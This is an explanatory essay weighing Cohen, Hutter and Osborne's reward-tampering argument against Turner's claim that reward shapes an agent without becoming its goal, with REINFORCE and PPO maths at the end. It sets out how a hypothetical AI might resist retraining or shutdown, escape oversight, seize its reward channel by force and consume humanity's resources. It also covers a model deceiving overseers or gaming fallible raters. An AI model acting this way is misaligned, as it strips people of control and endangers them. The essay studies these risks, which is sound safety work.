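# Whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward, and what this means for Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

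## The argument that an advanced agent will take over its own reward signal, and what it assumes about goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a reward, a number that grades its behaviour. Developers have used it to build programs that beat people at chess and Go, to steer autonomous cars, and to finish training most leading language models. They hope that a program that earns high reward will also do what they want. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a capable enough program might take control of the machinery that issues its reward, and then have no reason to do the task. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading.

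In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied when an agent would have tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning a means to some other goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) went further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, arguing that under six stated assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would take control of its reward and leave humanity without the resources to survive. The same year, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that reward shapes what a trained agent does without becoming what the agent wants. If Turner is right about the agents people build, the 2022 argument could be valid and still apply to none of them. Whether it applies depends largely on a premise about goals that is not among the six assumptions.

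### Agents, policies and training

In the basic model, an agent interacts in a loop with its environment, meaning everything outside the agent. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) writes this as $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy and $z_t$ is the agent's internal state, a running summary of its past.

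Each step also has a reward $r_t$. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count toward the total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and the agent is completely myopic. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. In Murphy's example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second looks about two seconds ahead. The agent in the 2022 argument looks much further ahead.

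The problem is hard because the agent does not know in advance how its actions affect its rewards. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of their argument in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to the pathologist William Thompson. He asked in 1933 how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a population of patients to cure the most people. Giving a patient the worse treatment lowers the chance of a cure, but the result helps the doctor learn which treatment is worse. An agent faces the same trade-off at every step between earning reward and learning which actions earn it.

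A policy does not improve by itself. A separate program, the training algorithm, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the light of what happened. Murphy writes it as

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ goes into the training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, but it need not also go into the policy. A chess network can learn from a reward for each win without ever receiving that reward as an input. Other designs include the reward in what the agent observes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this second convention to restate the problem formally. They treat rewards as part of the agent's observations and define the agent's utility as the sum of those rewards. Much of the later dispute depends on whether the agent observes its reward.

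Reinforcement learning also conventionally assumes that the agent cannot alter the mechanism that computes its reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, counts the computation of reward as part of the environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) places the reward mechanism outside the environment, but with the same assumption that the agent can influence what the mechanism measures and not the mechanism itself. This is roughly true for a program confined to a simulated board. For an agent that acts in the real world, however, the reward is a value in the memory of a computer that the agent can reach. The paper compares this agent to a grizzly that does tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, discovers that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hand.

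### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use a thought experiment to set aside the usual concern about reward, that it measures the wrong thing. In it, a magic box displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1, and is never wrong. A camera points at the box, and software converts the image into a number, which the agent receives as its reward. Nobody can write a program that describes the real world, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward and then choose actions that raise it.

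Cohen discussed an alternative to the camera, simply telling the agent to make the world better, in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. An agent selects actions by running some program on its past actions and observations, and he had seen no convincing account of where an English sentence would enter that program to produce the intended actions. Language models do act on written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards based on human ratings, and those ratings have to reach the training process through something physical, such as cables and memory cells.

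After the agent has been running for a while, it has a record of past rewards to explain. Write $b_t$ for the number on the box and $c_t$ for the number in front of the camera. Two hypotheses suggest themselves:

- the distal model, $r_t = b_t$: reward depends on the state of the world that the designers care about, which the box displays;
- the proximal model, $r_t = c_t$: reward depends on the physical signal that reaches the agent, whatever caused it.

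Cohen took the names from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about how a thought can be about a distant object instead of the nearer signals it causes. Two hypotheses are enough to show the difficulty, though there are others in between, such as the hypothesis that reward equals the number the software sends down the wire.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, $b_t = c_t$ at every past step, and both models predict every past reward exactly. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one of them predicted the data. Here neither predicted it better:

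$$\frac{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{history})}{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{history})} = \frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})} \times 1$$

No amount of the same experience would change the odds. Without an experiment, the agent's choice between the hypotheses depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

The two models lead to very different behavior. An agent convinced of the distal model tries to make the world better, because only that raises the number on the box. It might still gather power to make sure it succeeds, as Cohen concedes, but by construction it would use that power well. An agent convinced of the proximal model needs only to control what the camera picks up.

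An agent that considers both models possible can test which is right by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The software processes the camera's image, so the reward is 1. This contradicts the distal model's prediction, so the agent plans with the proximal model from then on.

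The central point of the 2022 paper is that the outcome of this test was never in doubt. Every reward comes through the channel, so no experiment can yield a reward that differs from what the channel delivered. The agent can therefore get evidence against the claim that reward tracks the world, but not against the claim that reward is whatever arrives. Tampering with the wire behind the camera would refute the camera version of the proximal model, but only in favour of a version even closer to the agent. Cohen and colleagues write that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a high reward to signal that something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself.

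One of the podcast's hosts asked Cohen whether the designers could run the paper test themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that telling the agent requires another signal, perhaps a button that the designers press to cancel a reward. He said a small amendment would let the proximal model account for that signal by defining reward as what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He allowed that designers might add enough such exceptions to make the proximal model far too complicated compared with its rival, and said he would like to see people work out whether that is reasonable.

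The argument also applies to rewards that don't come from boxes or cameras. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that detects a human smile. The agent can glue a photograph of a smiling person over the sensor. The argument doesn't require a badly chosen reward either, since the box is always right. This is why Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" here. The term covers agents that earn high reward by an unintended solution while the reward process stays intact, and to him it implies that a more careful specification would have solved the problem.

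### Six assumptions

The step from the magic box to advanced agents in general rests on six assumptions. Cohen defends them one by one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition on AI risk, and goes through them again in the interview. In order, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist if it were worse than the therapist at guessing where the depression comes from and what might relieve it.
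2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. If it cares only about its next five rewards and one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other, it should not bother with a test. If it has a long future and two comparably plausible hypotheses, it should. Cohen does not think this inevitable, since he has himself designed, in theory, a pessimistic agent that violates it.
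3. An advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. The proximal model does not have to be the favourite. It only has to escape dismissal before any evidence is in.
4. An experiment to separate the two models is possible, and its cost is small according to both of them. A myopic agent is the obvious exception, because even a short experiment uses up a large share of the time it cares about.
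5. If people cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, then the achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. The achievement in question is lasting control over the reward. Cohen has proposed an exception here as well: an agent sealed in a room with its human operator, whose concern for reward ends when the door opens.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. Humans are the suboptimal player, and the game is over energy and infrastructure.

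Of these assumptions, the one about inductive bias matters most, because the result of the magic-box calculation depended only on the prior odds. Cohen agrees that it fails for some agents, such as one that has only ever seen chessboards and only ever played chess. The hypothesis "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is far shorter than one that includes a planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. Such an agent would take the distal model for granted. It would also struggle to run a test, since it would have to find a sequence of pawn moves that sent a message to the people watching. Cohen says this agent believes that reward comes from winning at chess. Other people would say that it just wants to win at chess, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent.

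Cohen argues that the assumption holds more widely because economically useful agents will need detailed knowledge of the real world anyway. Once an agent's model of the world contains computers, cameras and offices, specifying the proximal model takes only a little more information. Pre-trained world models, which developers can reuse across agents, would reduce that extra information further. This argument seems right, though limited. Cohen also argues that an agent that dogmatically dismisses a hypothesis humans find reasonable is likely to dismiss other reasonable hypotheses too, and so to be less competent in general. That inference is weaker, because a learner could strongly favor one view of where its reward comes from and still be open-minded about everything else.

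Cohen estimated how likely his assumptions are to fail, deliberately tilting the odds towards human survival. The estimates are his own judgements and do not rest on any measurement. Supposing that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid his assumptions, he gave a 25 percent chance that the assumption about inductive bias fails for at least 35 percent of those agents, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent. He gave a 10 percent chance that every agent breaks at least one of the six assumptions.

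Suppose all six assumptions hold. The agent has tested the two models, adopted the proximal one, and now wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. If it only covered the lens, people would notice and switch it off, so it first has to put itself beyond their reach. Even then, a comet or cosmic ray might strike the camera, or a person might interfere with it. Cohen told the University of Oxford that the agent can always spend more energy on an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors. Raising the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ is a gain of less than one in a million, but an agent that counts nothing except reward has no reason to save that energy for anyone else. Humans need some of it to grow food. If control of the world's resources is achievable and the more capable player wins the contest for them, nothing remains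 for humans to live on. Cohen and colleagues later wrote that sufficiently capable reinforcement learners would probably recognize an incentive to escape oversight and secure their reward by force, provided that their available actions allow it and the other assumptions hold.

### The premise about goals

None of the six assumptions is that training with reward produces an agent that seeks reward. They presuppose a certain kind of agent, defined elsewhere, and describe how well it forms hypotheses, runs tests and competes. The abstract of the 2022 paper introduces an idealized agent that "makes observations that inform it about its goal". In his essay, Cohen uses "dangerous AI" only for a highly capable agent that has learned how the real world works, uses that knowledge to plan far ahead, and satisfies the six assumptions. The 2024 formalism defines the agent's utility as the sum of its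 rewards.

The goal assumption is that the agent plans toward a goal and treats its reward, or some similar observation, as evidence about that goal. The magic-box story relies on this assumption throughout. The distal and proximal models are hypotheses about what causes reward, and such hypotheses change an agent's plans only if the agent is planning to get reward. Otherwise, an agent could know that taping a 1 over the lens would produce a reward of 1 and still not do it. Greater intelligence would improve the agent's knowledge of the reward process, but would not necessarily give it any interest in using that knowledge.

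Later versions of the argument contain the same premise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents tampering as the only rational course "for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously". The paper makes the preliminary point that trained agents are like this, and that they keep trying to maximize the reward they anticipate even when no reward ever comes after deployment. Turner disputes that preliminary point.

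Cohen defends the goal assumption in his essay's discussion of hypothesis formation. He considers the objection that advanced agents will not form hypotheses about the origin of reward because they will not be trying to maximize it. He grants that a chess program could collect reward at a superhuman rate while trying only to win at chess. But he argues that some tasks, such as mastering a series of unfamiliar video games, require an agent to work out from its reward what it should be doing. He therefore expects the goal assumption to hold for agents with broad competence, but he does not claim that training with reward is enough to make it true.

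He also uses "reward" more broadly than for the number in Murphy's equations. He told Hear This Idea that reward is any observation the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, a category that can be called goal-information. It can include the score on a game's screen or a user's praise of a chatbot, but it need not be an evaluation. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what humans do and tries to infer their goal, so the recorded human actions take the place of the reward. The agent could form a proximal model there too. On that model, the purpose of the humans' actions might have been to have human-like actions entered into this very machine, in which case the agent should take over the machine and keep entering them. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this version as implausible from the start. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen,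 Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents in general, not only reinforcement learners, have an incentive to thwart human control.

The wider definition extends the argument to agents that never receive a numerical reward. But an agent that gets no goal-information while it acts could not carry out the paper test, because it would receive no reward to show which model was right. It could still pursue the reward it came to expect in training, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supposes, but it would have to act on whatever inductive bias training had left in it.

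Whether the argument applies to a given kind of agent therefore depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the agent choose actions by their predicted long-run consequences? A chess program that searches through possible lines of play chooses its moves by predicted consequences. A network that proposes a move at a glance may be doing some implicit form of planning, or may be following well-trained habits, and its moves alone do not reveal which. An agent that looks ahead only a few seconds does not qualify, however carefully it predicts.
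2. Does it receive goal-information while acting? The training algorithm always has the reward. The policy may never see it.
3. Does it take the proximal model seriously? An agent that knows only chessboards probably does not. One that knows about computers, and about its own place in one, has a much shorter way to go.
4. Would it choose reward without the task over the task without reward? In the magic-box world this is a choice between an improved world with the camera unplugged and an unimproved world with a 1 taped over the lens. Turner's term for an agent that reliably takes the taped 1 is a reward optimizer. Cohen's argument predicts that choice for a far-sighted planner that reads its reward and has been able to test the proximal model. Turner doubts that training on reward would usually produce an agent that makes it.

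## The objection that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner says he finished a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning still believing that trained agents try to maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that this belief is wrong about what reward does. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy's parameters, and in this way reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", as Turner puts it. The policy's goals, if it has any, depend on which of its internal computations those adjustments strengthened.

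### Three claims

The essay makes three claims, and a reader can accept some without the others.

The first claim is that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto's textbook introduces reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner quotes a well-known survey that describes the agent's job similarly. These descriptions are true of the training algorithm, which searches for policies that score well, but they do not describe what a policy computes when it picks an action. The search can produce a chess policy that scores well because it has learned thousands of good moves, and that contains nothing representing reward. Few people dispute this claim once it is spelled out. One commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems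 that acquire their own goals, complained only that the paper had already made the point.

Turner's second claim is that reward functions do not represent goals. He thinks most practitioners read a reward function like a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. On that reading, a reward for putting trash away expresses how good it is to have the trash put away. Turner instead regards a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement. His main counterexample to the usual reading is reward shaping, in which developers add rewards to speed up learning. A developer might reward a robot for every step toward a trash can, though nobody thinks a robot standing near a trash can is valuable in itself. In the forum version of the essay, Turner concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all". This is too strong, because he later grants that reward can be an agent's target,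 and because what developers mean by a reward does not determine what a policy trained on it will pursue.

The third claim is a prediction that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". This wording leaves room for a weaker, secondary interest in reward, which Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to have. Only this claim contradicts the goal assumption in Cohen's argument, and it is also the easiest to reject while keeping the rest. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, agreed that agents do not seek reward by definition but still considered various forms of reward seeking very likely.

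Turner has read Cohen's paper as relying on the definition. After a talk in which Yoshua Bengio cited the paper, Turner wrote that it advocates a very strong version of the view that policies will maximize some kind of reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. Cohen's wording sometimes invites this reading, as when he told Hear This Idea that reward is "that which is to be maximized for an RL agent". But he defends the goal assumption with a claim about competence, based on tasks whose aim an agent has to learn from its reward. Pointing out that reward is not a goal by definition does not refute that claim.

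### The trash robot and the button

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. He calls reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Pressing the button changes the robot's network so that whatever produced its recent behaviour becomes more likely to produce it again.

While the robot is putting trash away, the computations active in its network are mostly about trash. One might trigger a grasping movement when trash appears near the centre of the robot's view. Pressing the button strengthens computations like that one. Suppose the robot later learns, correctly, that the button causes these updates, and considers pressing it. It can predict that the update would make it press the button more often, and that no trash would be put away. Training has also never strengthened a computation that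 favoured updates for their own sake, so the robot has no motive to press the button.

A robot that thinks further ahead has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that presses buttons and puts away less trash, which is a bad outcome by the goal it has now. Turner thinks the same reasoning would protect most goals an agent might acquire.

The effect of a reward depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. Turner compares two people eating pizza. One went to the pizza shop because it was nearby and it would be fun to see friends, and the pleasure of eating strengthens those thoughts. The other was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, so eating strengthens a habit of acting for the sake of reward, which Turner calls a path to wireheading. In the robot, he expects thoughts about trash to come before thoughts about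 reward. Asked why an early-stage agent wouldn't think about reward, he replied that one could equally ask why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't think about making the walls blue.

The blue room comparison is weaker than it looks. Developers can train the robot in rooms of many colours, so that an interest in blue walls no longer leads to reward, but an interest in reward itself would still do so in any room. Language models have also learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, which later led Turner to withdraw this reply in their case.

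He also considers a robot that hits the button by accident while it is still trying things out. He agrees that this would make the robot more likely to hit it again, so he suggests keeping the button away until the robot can foresee what pressing it does. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. This is sensible advice, but it means the robot's indifference depends partly on careful developers.

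Jacob Cannell raised a different problem in the comments, about a similar example in which an agent avoids a large reward because of how the reward would change it. He argued that an agent that can predict such changes can presumably predict the reward too, and that any sensible agent that plans with a model would then go and get it. Turner answered that an agent could care about reward to some degree and still avoid it, much as people recognized vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry. Cannell is surely right that the agent would foresee both, but foreseeing reward gives an agent a reason to choose a plan only if it ranks plans by predicted reward. Some programs are built to do this, but the trash robot, as Turner describes it, is not.

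### Selection for reward and for whatever comes with it

There is an obvious reply to the trash robot. Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, so in the long run it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner answers that selecting for something does not in general produce agents that pursue it, and gives evolution and reproductive fitness as a counterexample. He also has a more concrete answer. Suppose that in training an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal location, and that the goal is the only red object around. One policy seeks reward, another seeks the location, and another seeks red objects. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in training, then for equally skilled policies

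$$J(\pi_{\text{reward}}) = J(\pi_{\text{location}}) = J(\pi_{\text{red}})$$

Reinforcement learning selects policies by differences in reward, so it cannot distinguish between policies that earn the same reward in training. Which one it produces depends on inductive bias. The same was true of the magic box, where the agent's history did not determine which hypothesis about reward was right, so the hypothesis the agent favored depended on its inductive bias.

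Sam Ringer discusses an actual case in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a post that restates part of Turner's argument. In a video game called CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running to the right. Ringer first thought that the agent wanted the coin in training and something else in the test. He came to think that nothing had changed between the two. Reward for reaching the coin had selected equally for moving toward the coin and for always moving right.

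Ringer's larger point is that the model never receives any reward. Usually, the model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent then changes the parameters to make the better-scoring actions more likely. He says that if the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious, and wake again slightly altered. He compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

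Ringer concludes that whatever goal a model learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward, since the model doesn't see the reward. That does not follow, because people pursue things they will never observe, such as the welfare of descendants born after their death, and a model could learn about reward from other sources. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly. Ringer is more convincing when he says that training may or may not produce a model with goals at all. He also accepts that training could favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with its overseer's ratings, and that such a model might deceive the overseer to score well.

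The policies are equal only while reward and task coincide. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human ratings, doubted that they would. In his comment on Turner's essay, he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to beat trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Avoiding this would require reward to match the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

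In a comment, Lukas Finnveden said he thought Turner's picture was plausible if reward matches the task almost perfectly except when the AI seizes control of the reward. He thought it less plausible if there are always small gaps, as when people rate an AI's answers and the AI can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what they will rate highly. As an invented example, suppose that in 2 percent of cases the raters approve a wrong answer and would reject the right one. A policy that always answers correctly averages a reward of 0.98 per answer, while a policy that predicts the raters perfectly and aims for approval averages 1. This small difference favors the second policy throughout training.

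Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might acquire motives, replied that training need not produce the policy with slightly more reward. Many training methods include regularization, which penalizes some networks regardless of their reward and could lead training to favour the lower-scoring policy. But inductive bias might equally favour reward seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because it reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought more often. Turner had considered a version of this in 2022. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its reward-focused computations, while only mazes strengthen its maze-solving ones. He answered that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. This restates that the two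 kinds of agent are equally rewarded, but does not show which kind training would produce. Turner's reply about selection therefore defeats the claim that reward seeking is inevitable, but it gives little reason to think reward seeking unlikely, least of all when the reward comes from fallible judges.

### The scope of the objection

In the original essay, Turner writes about reinforcement learning agents in general. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly, making actions followed by high reward more likely, without needing a model that predicts the consequences of actions. He had already set aside the theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, because they require more exploration than a real agent could survive. He also acknowledged that he had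 not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter, Cohen's co-author, defined to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner concedes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

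Planning programs lie between these cases. Turner expects to draw similar conclusions about many of them, including programs that search through possible moves and use a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. He thinks the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search done while choosing an action. By that measure, Cohen's idealized agent is close to AIXI, since it chooses its actions by predicting their consequences.

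Cohen doesn't think the training method will keep advanced agents from making reward their goal. He said on the Hear This Idea podcast that a sufficiently advanced neural network would somehow have to do something like hypothesis testing within its own computation. He also asked whether an agent could really maximize reward far better than any person without trying to, though he acknowledges that it could in a narrow domain. The question has some force in a broad domain, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an agent that tries very hard to do the rewarded task can also collect a great deal of reward.

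### Two meanings of "reward maximizer"

Part of the dispute is about words. Cohen's chess agent is certain that reward comes only from winning. If it faced Turner's choice between a win with no reward recorded and a reward written into the computer's memory without a win, it would play to win, because it expects no reward from anything else. Turner would not count this agent as a reward optimizer, but Cohen counts it as a reward maximizer with a huge inductive bias toward the distal model.

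| Agent | Reward maximizer in Cohen's sense | Reward optimizer in Turner's sense | Would tamper with the signal it pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program certain that reward comes only from winning | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot certain that its goal is to hear praise from users | Yes | Only if praise is its training reward | Yes |
| Far-sighted planner that has tested the proximal model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

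The chatbot in Cohen's interview is certain that success means hearing phrases such as "perfect, that's great", but it considers various possible causes of hearing them, including interference with what its microphone picks up. If its developers trained it on something else, such as ratings it never saw, then praise is not its reward in Turner's sense. The chatbot could therefore fail to meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer and still behave as Cohen fears. Turner's objection is about the number used in training, but Cohen's argument applies to any goal-information an agent might pursue.

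Cohen prefers his own usage because it makes clear that the harmless chess program requires an enormous inductive bias. Once designers know that, they can try to create the bias or check whether it is missing. In his essay, he says his critics confuse the fact that an agent will probably consider the distal model with the claim that it will consider only that model. He credits them with correcting earlier writing on AI alignment, which in his view assumed that agents would consider only the proximal model.

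His translation fits the chess program better than the trash robot. The chess program doesn't know about the memory cell that records its wins, whereas the robot knows exactly what the button does, and an experiment with the button would give it no reason to change its plans. The robot's certainty is about its goal. This weakens one of Cohen's arguments for the assumption about inductive bias, that an agent is dogmatic, and so less competent, if it won't consider the proximal model. That criticism is fair for an agent with false beliefs about how the world works, but a robot with accurate beliefs and a settled goal has dismissed no hypothesis about the world and need not be less capable.

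The substantive disagreement is over whether training leaves the agent's goal open. If the agent treats new rewards as evidence about what it should pursue, the proximal model remains possible and the magic box argument still applies. If training has already fixed the goal on something that used to accompany reward, the agent can learn about a new reward without changing its goal. Turner expects goals to become fixed in this way, while Cohen expects broadly competent agents to keep them open. Neither thought experiment can settle the disagreement, because Turner stipulates that the button strengthened computations about trash and Cohen stipulates an agent that plans to get reward.

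### Control of the button without an interest in reward

Turner credits his insight to many conversations with Quintin Pope, but a remark by Pope, quoted in a footnote to the essay, makes the insight less reassuring. Pope thought the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, "if only to ensure its values aren't updated in a way it wouldn't endorse". He classed this as convergent power-seeking, which means acquiring control because it is useful for almost any goal. Whoever holds the button could retrain the trash robot to water plants and ignore trash, so a robot that plans ahead and cares about trash has a reason to take the button from its trainer, even if it never presses it.

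To the trainer, this would look much like the start of Cohen's scenario, but the later steps could differ. Cohen's agent always gains something by making its future reward a little more secure. The robot needs to control the button only enough to keep its goal from changing. But people could also switch it off or retrain it by other means, so securing the button might not be enough. How much more control it would seek depends on how far ahead it plans and how much trash it wants to put away.

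In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar give this concern a more formal basis. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Turner's reply about selection implies that this set can be large. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some goal from the set and then faces a choice between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that the agent is still likely to have incentives to seek power. An agent could therefore resist human control without ever having wanted reward. It would still need to have a goal, and Ringer's doubt about whether training must produce one applies here as much as it does to Cohen's agent.

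## Policy-gradient agents that never observe their reward

In a 2023 note, Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE is one of the simplest of these, and its update rule is short enough to show exactly what reward does.

### The REINFORCE update

Suppose an agent takes a single action and then gets a reward. If $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and $r(a)$ is the reward for it, the expected reward is

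$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$$

Training should move the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a)$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. It turns the gradient into an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. A training algorithm can estimate such an average by letting the policy act, without any model of the environment. The resulting update, which Williams (1992) presented in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, is

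$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy took, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The baseline $b$ is often a running average of past rewards, in which case the update makes the action more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Subtracting $b$ does not change the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every action's reward favors none of them. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward.

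In a longer task, one reward may arrive at the end of an episode. REINFORCE then multiplies it by the sum of the $\nabla \ln \pi$ terms for every action in the episode. If a robot circles a table twice before tidying a room, the reward reinforces the circling too. The effect of irrelevant actions averages out only over many episodes. Turner describes credit assignment as working out which thoughts and decisions led to a reward, and REINFORCE does this only statistically.

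The reward appears once in the update, as a multiplier. In Williams's networks, input from the environment passes through the units and produces an action. The environment returns $r$, the algorithm broadcasts it to all the units, and each unit changes its weights. The calculation that picks the action does not use $r$. The multiplier carries no information about where the reward came from, so a reward of 1 has the same effect on the weights whether it came from a better world or from a piece of paper in front of the camera.

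Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a refinement introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO replaces $r - b$ with an estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a learned value function. PPO also limits how much one round of training can change the policy. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes, in the form given by *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026),

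$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a successful action's probability by more than 20 percent in one round does not increase the objective further. Reward now acts through the advantage, but it is still only a training signal. The value function predicts reward, but the policy can choose actions without using that prediction.

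### A large reward that the agent rarely finds

A simplified version of Turner's trash robot shows what follows from this. The robot has three actions and a separate score for each, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score means a likelier action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write out the exact gradient for this case. The expected update to an action's score, before multiplying by the step size, is

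$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. In the example, $\bar{r} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.000001 \times 10 = 0.50001$.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Expected update to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.000001 | +0.0000095 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.499999 | −0.25 |

Pressing the button gives ten times as much reward as tidying, but its expected update is about 26,000 times smaller because the robot almost never presses it. This expected update is an average over possible training runs. In a run of 1,000 trials, the chance of at least one press is about 0.1 percent. In the other 99.9 percent of runs, training would go exactly the same way if the reward for pressing the button were a million.

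One accidental press would also have little effect, raising the probability of pressing from 1 in a million to about 1.8 in a million at a step size of 0.04 with no baseline. Turner advised keeping the button away from a robot that is still trying things out. In this example, the robot would need several accidental presses before pressing became a habit, though each would have a larger effect at a larger step size.

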